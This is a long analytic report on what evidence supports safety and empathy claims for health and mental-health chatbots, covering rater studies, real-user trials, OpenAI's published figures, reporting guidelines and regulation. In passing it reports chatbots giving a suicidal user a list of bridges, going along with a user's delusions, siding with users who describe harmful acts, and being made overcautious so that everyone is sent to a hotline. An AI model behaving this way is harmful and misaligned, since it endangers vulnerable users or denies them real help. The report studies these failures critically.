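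Another objection is that forum physicians are a weak comparison, since they are volunteers answering strangers, perhaps between other tasks. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (2024) used questions from autistic patients in China. In that study, 44% of the empathy ratings for physicians were 4 or higher, compared with 62% for ChatGPT and 36% for another chatbot, ERNIE Bot. These are single ratings, not averages of three, but the tenfold gap on Reddit depends on which physicians and chatbot a study compares.

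Ayers and colleagues also did not follow up the people who had posted the questions, and they acknowledge that patients might judge empathy differently. *Large Language Models and Empathy*, a systematic review published in 2024, overlooks this distinction when it reports that "patients preferred" the chatbot's responses in 78.6% of cases, since no patients had rated them.

### What patients and caregivers think

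Later studies collected ratings from people closer to the patient's position, and these mostly favored the chatbot, as the clinicians' ratings had. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had 1,454 members of the public read one answer each, drawn from 65 of the Reddit exchanges, and imagine that they had asked the question. Participants rated the chatbot 3.25 for empathy on average and the physicians 2.60. This 0.65-point gap is less than half the 1.5-point gap in the original study.

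Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, recruited 45 people who had or had had cancer. Each rated answers to 10 of the 100 cancer questions, and the team compared their scores with those of three physicians for the same texts:

| Author of the answers | People with cancer | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.01 | 2.24 |
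| Claude, first version | 3.35 | 3.51 |

The people with cancer rated both slightly lower, so the chatbot's lead hardly changed. The paper suggests that patients and physicians may value different things in a message, but a difference of about 0.2 points could also mean that these three physicians were a little lenient. The patients were mostly white men over 65 and hadn't asked the questions themselves. The team stopped at 45 participants instead of the planned 200 after seeing a clear result.

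Patients don't always favour the chatbot. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (2025), a patient panel found physicians and a chatbot about equally trustworthy when the message called for general education about cancer. When it called for a medical decision, the panel judged the chatbot's response untrustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49% of its ratings, compared with 7% for physicians.

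In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) looked at which qualities of an answer go with satisfaction. They collected 1,146 sets of ratings from 191 caregivers, who read GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections in brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic styles. Each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53, and each extra point for empathy by 1.48. Comprehensiveness made no clear difference after adjusting for the other qualities. The most common complaint was that an answer was too long or slow to get to the point.

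Empathy also divided the caregivers more than any other quality. Some felt supported, while others found the warmth fake or patronising and trusted the information less because of it. An average empathy score can't represent both groups. Caregivers found disclaimers reassuring when the stakes were high and irritating when the question was simple. Users therefore have no single view of disclaimers, which the three psychiatrists also disagreed about.

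User ratings can't replace clinical ones, because a caregiver could be satisfied with an unsafe answer, such as one that delays a trip to hospital. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out qualities that take medical expertise to judge, including how harmful a response might be.

### Knowing that a chatbot wrote it

Studies usually hide the author from raters, which makes the comparison between texts fairer. But people who open ChatGPT know that they are talking to a chatbot. Ruben and colleagues varied what readers believed by telling some that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, whether or not it was true. The average empathy ratings were:

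| | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |

With truthful labels, readers rated the chatbot's responses 3.30 and the physicians' 2.58, a lead of 0.72 points for the chatbot. When readers thought a physician had written both, the lead was 1.07 points. The team excluded readers who couldn't name the stated author, and the remaining groups were uneven (476 told "chatbot" and 978 told "physician"), so the exclusions may have affected the size of the label's effect.

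Other experiments used participants' own problems. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones, but learning that a message came from AI made them feel less heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, recipients felt equally heard by both when the labels were truthful. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues gave 6,282 people across nine studies only AI-written replies. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written.

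The effect extends to conversations. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI built more closeness than humans did only when participants thought their partner was human. In the first study, 322 people exchanged questions by text with a partner they believed to be human, but half were talking to an AI (PsyPost, *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*).

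AI replies sometimes keep their ratings advantage even when they are truthfully labeled. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between human and AI replies, knowing which was which. People chose humans 57% to 62% of the time, according to Michael Inzlicht's website, but when they chose AI, they rated its replies higher. So a blinded empathy score probably overstates how cared for a user will feel, by an amount that varies from study to study.

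A label that makes a response feel colder may not make it less influential. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), AI-written political messages shifted readers' views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and labelling them as AI did not significantly change that effect. The same may not be true of health advice, but if it is, a user could find a chatbot insincere and still follow a dangerous suggestion.

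### Single replies and conversations

Rating single replies can make a chatbot look safer than it is. If 1% of replies are unsafe and the failures are independent, a 20-reply conversation has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. Failures in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent, because each reply becomes part of what the model responds to next. In the month-long delusions study, four of the fifteen models went along with the fictional man's ideas throughout.

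Some problems only become visible across several turns. Taking a user's side in an argument may be kind once but harmful if repeated, and a rater who reads each reply separately might reasonably pass every one. Quartz reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models backed users 49% more often than people did, including when users described something dishonest or harmful.

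Single-message tests can also underrate a chatbot that asks a sensible question before giving advice, because the question never gets an answer. This was part of OpenAI's objection to the ChatGPT Health triage test. Testing whole conversations fixes this problem, but someone has to play the user, and most teams use another language model for that role.

### Models alone and models with people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether results obtained without real users hold for real users. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The team randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants had to name conditions that might explain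 the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had language models play the participants:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated user with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

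People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people left out important details in their first message, and only 7 of the 16 added more later. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct. A clinician rating the chatbot's replies would have seen the right condition in most conversations without knowing that many users left it out of their final answers.

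Small differences in what users wrote could also change the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated users inflated the scores, and their results for naming conditions had no relationship to real people's results in the same scenario. The simulation therefore couldn't be used to predict where people would struggle. For choosing care, the relationship was weak. This is a reason for caution about VERA-MH and the other tests described earlier that rely on simulated users. Those tests can show how a chatbot responds to a particular kind of message, but not how often real users will send it or what they will do next. However, Bean and colleagues used one fairly simple simulation, and a better one might predict more.

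The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out symptoms, and someone with a real headache may try harder or panic. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so the percentages are probably out of date. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. But Bean and colleagues' main point applies to newer models too, because a higher score for the model alone would not show that people using it do better.

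### Whether people get better

Research on therapy gives some reason to expect a warm response to help. Quartz cites a review by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues of 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients, in which a stronger bond between patient and therapist was associated with better results. But that bond develops over a course of treatment, and a stranger's rating of one paragraph is a poor measure of it. Pleasant responses can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues found that a single agreeable answer made people surer that they were right and less willing to admit their part in a conflict.

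Clinical trials measure benefit directly. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems to the chatbot Therabot or a waiting list, and prompted the Therabot group to use it daily for four weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure compares users with themselves before treatment. The chatbot's effect is their improvement minus the waiting list's, so it is smaller if people on the waiting list also improved.

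*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbots reduced depression relative to the questionnaire group, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot was not significantly better than ChatGPT. With 185 people in three groups, the margin of error on the difference between the two chatbots is at least a third of a standard deviation either way, so the trial can't show that they were equally good.

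Pooled results are similar. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, reports an average improvement in depression of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, with considerable variation between them, and almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight. A rater who admired a chatbot's responses to anxious people could not have predicted the anxiety result from the text.

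These trials are good evidence that some chatbots can relieve depression, at least in the short term, but they don't validate clinicians' ratings. To do that, researchers would need to have clinicians rate several chatbots' responses, randomly assign people to those chatbots, and see whether the higher-rated ones produced better results. Evidence on longer-term effects is also thin. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter et al., 2026) found a large average advantage for AI-assisted messages on empathy (1.02 standard deviations, from four studies), but mixed results for patient satisfaction and no study that directly assessed long-term trust.

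### The case for screening responses first

Response ratings still have an advantage over trials, because researchers can read a dangerous response before any user does. When Stanford researchers sent chatbots the message about a lost job and tall bridges, one replied with a list of bridges, according to Quartz. No one should wait for a trial to find out whether a suicidal person would use that list.

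Trials are also too small to find rare dangers. If none of a trial's 106 chatbot users came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be nearly 3%. A team can test thousands of responses in a day, including responses to situations it would be unethical to put a volunteer in. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting people at risk, and they recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed in such experiments.

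Screening responses works better for rejecting a chatbot than for approving one. A response that gives a lethal dose is reason enough to hold back a release, even though some users would ignore it; Bean and colleagues saw users steer a conversation away from a chatbot's mistakes. But a set of safe responses can't rule out harm that arises when a user leaves out a symptom, misunderstands good advice or comes back every night for a month.

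### Which claims need users

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This response contains dangerous advice | Clinicians' ratings, with the response published |
| Clinicians find one chatbot's responses warmer than another's | Blinded ratings by several clinicians |
| Patients feel understood | Ratings by patients who know that a chatbot is replying, ideally to their own messages |
| The chatbot stays safe over long conversations | Ratings of whole conversations, including some with real users |
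| The chatbot helps people decide when to seek care | A randomised study of people using it |
| The chatbot relieves depression | A controlled trial that measures symptoms |
| The chatbot works as well as a therapist | A trial that compares the two |

The last claim needs the most evidence, because showing that users do better than people on a waiting list isn't enough. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms*, a 2025 trial in Israel, has the right kind of design. According to ReachMD, it randomly assigned 995 distressed students to a chatbot platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks, and assessed them again three months after treatment ended.

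## What should be shown before a safety claim is made

One dangerous response is enough to show that a chatbot can fail, but showing that it is safe takes far more evidence. Several other claims fall between these two in strength, and authors overclaim when they publish a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the minimum evidence needed to support each. An asterisk marks a requirement with some basis in published guidance. The other requirements are inferences from the calculations and studies described earlier.

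| Claim | Raters | Prompts and repeats | Outcomes and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gave an unsafe response | One, or two if the verdict depends on clinical judgement | One prompt, published with the response* | None |
| Raters found these responses acceptable | At least two, scoring every response independently* | Any set, published with the responses*; no repeats | None |
| The unsafe rate for a defined group of messages is below X | At least four*, with a test of how many unsafe responses they miss | A random sample from that group: about 3 ÷ X prompts if every response is safe | A new test when the model changes |
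| Chatbot A is safer than chatbot B | At least four*, blinded, each scoring both chatbots | The same sample for both, with at least six prompts that only one chatbot fails | A new test when either model changes |
| The product is safe for a stated use | A panel that rates whole conversations | Conversations with real users as well as test messages | A controlled trial that counts adverse events*, then continuous monitoring* |

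The published requirements come from several fields. Ten Hove and colleagues set a minimum of two raters for measuring agreement. Hillis and Schartz set a minimum of four for radiology studies that generalise to other readers, so applying that number to psychologists is a judgement. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask authors to report their prompts, the responses, the model's version and the dates of testing. All five claims require this information. The trial and monitoring requirements come from advice to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

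For the third claim, somebody must be able to sample from the group of messages, as with "messages mentioning suicide that users sent to this app in May" but not "messages from people in distress."

For the fourth claim, the raters' severity largely cancels out, but any difference between the two chatbots' tests can produce a false ranking. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reported early results in which GPT-5 got more top ratings than Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet. GPT-5 had talked to simulated users played by GPT-5, Claude Opus to users played by Claude Opus, and Claude Sonnet to users played by GPT-4. Claude Opus then judged all the conversations, including its own. The ranking might therefore reflect the chatbots, the simulated users or the judge.

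Belli and colleagues called these results preliminary and published evidence against their own judge. In a check with 15 clinicians, the judge and a clinician both chose "best practice" 162 times, but in another 143 cases the judge gave that rating while the clinician chose "missed opportunity" or "neutral". The clinicians also disagreed with one another. The team then revised the rubric and trained the raters, and the later validation study found the much higher agreement described earlier.

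A real difference between models on the test prompts may also not hold on other prompts. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider set those questions represent. An author who has shown a difference only on the test prompts should write that a model "did better on these prompts", not that it "is safer".

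Even a perfect score on test messages isn't enough to support the fifth claim, because people using a chatbot can do much worse than the chatbot does alone. The claim should also specify who will use the chatbot and in what circumstances, since it might be safe for adults with mild depression who see a doctor every month but unsafe for a teenager using it alone at night.

### What the author of the 30-prompt study may write

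The author of the invented study may publish this sentence:

> In March 2026, one psychologist judged 27 of 30 responses from version 2.1 of the chatbot clinically appropriate and none unsafe. Our team wrote the messages, and the chatbot answered each once. Nobody else scored the responses.

The data don't support either of these:

- "The chatbot responds appropriately to 90% of messages from people in distress."
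- "The chatbot is safe for people in distress."

The first claim is justified only if messages written by the team represent what users send and one psychologist's judgment represents the profession's. The second claim is even less justified, because 30 safe responses can't rule out an unsafe rate of nearly one in ten, and nobody in distress took part.

A limitations paragraph doesn't fix either sentence, because it would have to withdraw the claim rather than qualify it. "The chatbot was safe in our sample" has a similar problem. The study shows that the psychologist rated the responses safe, but the sentence omits that a person made this judgement.

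Having a second psychologist score all 30 responses would support the second claim in the table but not the third, which requires testing different prompts.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of evidence about the update. The table shows how much less often the new model gave a bad response according to each kind of evidence.

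| Evidence | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from real conversations | GPT-5, August version | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated tests | GPT-5, previous version | 89% | 61% | 94% |

The last row converts published pass rates to failure rates. For example, the pass rate on psychosis and similar problems rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%.

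The headline figure comes only from the first row. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings can't confirm or refute the estimates from real conversations.

These estimates from real conversations support the claim that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's own rules more often. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and outside experts reviewed them. The company then used the guides both to train the model and to measure the result, so any danger missing from the guides will be missed in both steps.

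OpenAI also reports the reduction without the underlying rates. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which are very different for users. For suicide and self-harm, the company attributes the fall to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so the estimate describes the whole product.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed 1,814 responses, of which 677 concerned psychosis and similar problems, 630 suicide and self-harm, and 507 emotional reliance. This review is much larger than most in the field, and it is the only one of the three layers in which clinicians scored the responses. It supports a limited version of the fourth claim, that clinicians working with OpenAI found fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o on difficult cases.

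OpenAI doesn't report a confidence interval, how many clinicians rated each response, or whether they knew which model had written it. It also doesn't report how often clinicians objected to each model's responses, which makes the precision of the 39% reduction hard to judge. If the 677 responses were split evenly between the two models and clinicians objected to half of GPT-4o's, the usual formula for a ratio of two rates gives an interval of about 26% to 50% for the reduction. If they objected to only a tenth, the interval runs from a 3% increase to a 64% reduction. The higher objection rate is more plausible because OpenAI chose hard cases.

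Clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of responses, which OpenAI calls "fair". Agreement at that level could mean a kappa of 0.48 or 0.19, depending on how often the clinicians objected, as the example with 74% agreement showed.

The improvement still stands despite imperfect agreement, and the clinicians' errors may even hide some of it. Suppose each clinician catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly objects to 15% of good ones. Two such clinicians would agree about 73% of the time. If the true rate of bad responses fell from 40% to 15%, a 63% drop, the share they objected to would fall from 41% to 25%, a drop of only 40%. This assumes that their error rates are the same for both models. If they recognised the new model and expected it to be better, their errors could exaggerate the improvement instead.

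OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports automated tests in which language models graded the responses. The new model did better on these tests, but OpenAI built them around difficult conversations that its existing models weren't yet handling well. OpenAI warns that the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use.

The same warning applies to the size of the improvement. If two equally good chatbots each fail on 10% of messages, and their failures are unrelated, then on a test made only of messages the first always fails, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%.

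The addendum's figures fit this explanation. Failures fell by 90% and 95% on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, but by 47% and 44% on two older tests for self-harm. The self-harm failures may also have fallen less because OpenAI had already worked on suicide and self-harm, which left less to improve.

Training can also inflate test scores. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns that developers can optimise a model for one test set in ways that worsen its performance on other tasks and data. A company that trains a model on a set of rules and tests it on the same rules should expect some inflation, even if it keeps the test conversations out of training.

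None of the three layers measured what happened to users, so the 65–80% figure is not an estimate of how much harm the update prevented, although a reader could easily mistake it for one.

OpenAI's next detailed announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), contains less information about raters. It describes changes that help the model notice risks that build up over time, and reports that "safe-response performance" improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no clinician ratings of those responses, agreement figures, starting rates or number of test conversations.

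The new figures also can't be compared with the October ones, because they are increases in safe responses and the October figures were reductions in unsafe ones. A rise from 60% to 90% safe responses, for example, is a 50% increase in safe responses but a 75% reduction in unsafe ones. The May announcement does include a check on ordinary conversations, in which users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the new safety information. This check matters because a chatbot can improve its safety score by becoming cautious with everyone.

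Such announcements would be much easier to assess if they included the failure rate before and after, the number of raters per response, each model's results with uncertainty intervals, and a sample of the responses on which clinicians disagreed. OpenAI could publish invented examples of those responses to protect users' privacy.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Three guidelines cover parts of this kind of study. CHART (Huo et al., 2025) is the closest fit because it covers studies of chatbots that summarise evidence or give health advice. Before writing it, the team reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of testing or the number of prompts. The team then used a survey of 531 people and a 48-member panel to choose 12 items with 39 parts.

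Huo and colleagues ask researchers to report the number and characteristics of their raters, whether the raters knew which chatbot they were scoring, and the standard used to define success. Researchers should also publish all their prompts, explain where the prompts came from and who wrote them, and report whether each went into a separate chat. They should explain how they chose the sample size and describe any check on whether the chatbot's responses were reproducible.

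No item in CHART explicitly mentions agreement between raters. Authors who measured it would probably report it under statistical methods, but a team could follow the whole checklist without measuring it.

The older Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS; Kottner et al., 2011) fill this gap. Researchers who follow the GRRAS checklist identify both the population of things rated and the population of raters. In a chatbot study with two psychologists as raters, they would therefore have to say whether the two represent psychologists in general, specialists in suicide prevention or only themselves. The checklist also covers how researchers chose the numbers of raters and items, whether the raters worked independently, and how uncertain the resulting coefficients are.

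TRIPOD-LLM, another guideline from 2025, covers biomedical studies of language models more broadly. Under this guideline, studies with outcomes that need subjective judgement should report the assessors' qualifications, their instructions and their agreement with one another. A study of empathy or appropriateness would benefit from using all three guidelines, with CHART for what to report about the chatbot and the other two for what to report about the raters.

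NIST's 2026 publications focus more on computation than on clinicians. The February publication recommends that evaluators state whether their estimate covers a fixed set of questions or a wider population of questions, because the two need different confidence intervals. The standard error that most papers use suits the wider population, but it makes the interval for a fixed set too wide because it includes uncertainty from sampling the questions. NIST also uses results from 22 language models to demonstrate mixed models, a statistical method that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

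NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft voluntary practices and acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its guide to good practice.

Following these guidelines doesn't make a design adequate. A report of the 30-prompt study could satisfy every item in CHART by stating that one psychologist, who knew which chatbot was being tested, scored 30 messages, and that the team chose 30 because the psychologist had only one afternoon available. This would help readers see how weak the evidence was, but it wouldn't make the evidence any stronger.

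Huo and colleagues say that CHART is not a tool for judging a study's quality, and that no such tool yet exists for studies of chatbot health advice. A paper's claim to have "followed CHART" is therefore about how it was written up. CHART also doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, which have their own guidelines.

### What regulators require

Regulators mostly judge a product by its intended use. In the US, software intended to diagnose or treat depression is a medical device, and its maker usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it, though the agency leaves some low-risk functions alone. A general chatbot that people happen to use for the same purpose may fall outside those rules.

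The FDA has not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026 and found none of this kind. The FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July, but Motivista isn't a conversational AI.

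#### The November 2025 advisory meeting

In November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers what evidence it should want for an imaginary product, a prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records advice that goes far beyond rating responses:

- Trials should measure clinical outcomes, including what patients report, and enrol people like those who will use the product.
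- The analysis should count missed cases and adverse events.
- For a chatbot that diagnoses and treats people without a clinician, independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period.
- Monitoring after release should collect the same kinds of evidence as the trials before it.

The committee also thought a waiting list might not be an ideal comparison for such studies. The Therabot trial described earlier used one, so by this advice its design would be a weak example to follow in an application to the FDA. The agency had asked whether benchmarks or model-based evaluation could be another way to demonstrate benefits and risks, but the summary does not record an endorsement of either.

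#### The August 2026 discussion paper

Nine months later, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical device. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects. Moen's page describes no public follow-up to the November meeting, which overlooks this paper but is right that no guidance has appeared.

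The most detailed account comes from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications. The paper suggests assessing devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, first with benchmarks and then in increasingly realistic clinical settings. Several of its ideas bear directly on studies that use raters:

- The thing to test is the finished product, not the language model inside it.
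- The people who judge the responses should be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. The same would apply to a language model acting as judge.
- Where a question has no single right answer, the comparison could be with a panel's consensus or with a typical clinician.
- Sending everyone to an emergency department would count as a failure, as would sending too few.

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks the public how large such studies should be, so it hasn't settled the question that matters most for a small study. It is also unclear which chatbots the eventual rules would cover. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the paper doesn't specify which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

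#### Advertising, state laws, the UK and the EU

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates advertising whether or not the product is a medical device. Under the FTC Act, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Claims of health benefits require "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which under the commission's 2022 guidance generally means randomised controlled trials in people. Clinicians' ratings of 30 responses therefore couldn't justify an advertisement claiming that a chatbot relieves depression. A company that quotes a university paper in an advertisement becomes responsible for what the quotation implies, although the paper itself isn't an advertisement.

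Covington's *FDA to convene advisory committee meeting on genAI mental health devices* (2025) lists Illinois among the states that had acted by September 2025. Illinois's law bars companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law sets a number of raters or prompts, or a maximum acceptable failure rate.

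In the US, the UK and the EU, software intended for diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and its maker must carry out a clinical evaluation. The EU's AI Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Parks, Travers and colleagues observe in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* that regulators never assess most of the digital products that claim to treat mental health problems, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the evidence.

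| Source | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and EU device laws | Binding on makers of medical devices | Evidence of safety and performance for the intended use |
| FTC Act | Binding on advertisers | A reasonable basis before making a claim |
| Illinois and California laws | Binding on the companies they cover | Limits on AI therapy in Illinois; a suicide protocol in California |
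| FTC health guidance | Explains a binding duty | Generally, randomised trials for health benefits |
| FDA committee's advice | None | Trials, adverse events and monitoring |
| FDA discussion paper | None | Public comments |
| CHART, GRRAS and TRIPOD-LLM | None, unless a journal requires them | Full reporting |
| NIST publications | Voluntary | Clear statistical methods and assumptions |

When a researcher publishes a small study of someone else's chatbot, usually only research ethics and the journal's rules govern how strong the evidence must be. Legal duties about evidence fall mainly on companies.

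### Whether high standards do harm

Requiring more evidence takes time, and people disagree about who the delay harms. At the FDA's November meeting, Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that these devices should require randomised trials, and doubted that anyone could properly evaluate systems that change constantly. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to protect themselves when users were harmed. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, maker of the chatbot Ash, replied in effect that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and that existing rules already cover them.

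Parks and colleagues, who work for the chatbot maker Unmind, take a middle position. They argue that developers have an ethical obligation to show that their products are safe, but that hindering progress also has a downside. One patient told them that the alternative to AI therapy "is to receive nothing". That is a good reason to run trials quickly but a weaker reason to skip them, because someone with no other care also has nobody to notice when a chatbot gives bad advice.

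The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this, partly because a trial tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

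Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after a user has encountered them. It also works only if somebody learns of the harm, and a person who stops replying to a chatbot may have recovered, lost interest or died. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for evidence when problems are mild and common than when they are rare and irreversible.

For the first claim in the table, a warning can meet a lower standard than a reassurance, because the published response is proof enough. Requiring researchers to recruit four raters and sample 300 prompts before reporting that a chatbot had told someone to stop a medication abruptly would protect nobody.

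But false warnings also do harm. They can drive people away from the only help they have, or push developers to make a chatbot so cautious that it sends everyone to a hotline. How much evidence a warning needs depends on what it asks people to do. Acting on it makes sense when:

chance it is right × harm avoided > chance it is wrong × cost of acting needlessly

If the burden of rereading a response is a hundredth of the harm it might prevent, a 1% chance that the warning is right is enough to justify rereading. Withdrawing a chatbot requires a chance above one in three if withdrawing a safe one would do half as much harm as leaving a dangerous one in place.

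The same formula explains why reassurances usually need more evidence. A clinic that believes a false reassurance may expose hundreds of patients to an unsafe chatbot, and nobody will be looking for the problem.

A warning that includes a rate needs as much evidence as a reassurance that includes one. The 51.6% figure for ChatGPT Health comes from four cases, which are too few to show either how often the product fails in emergencies or that it handles them correctly.
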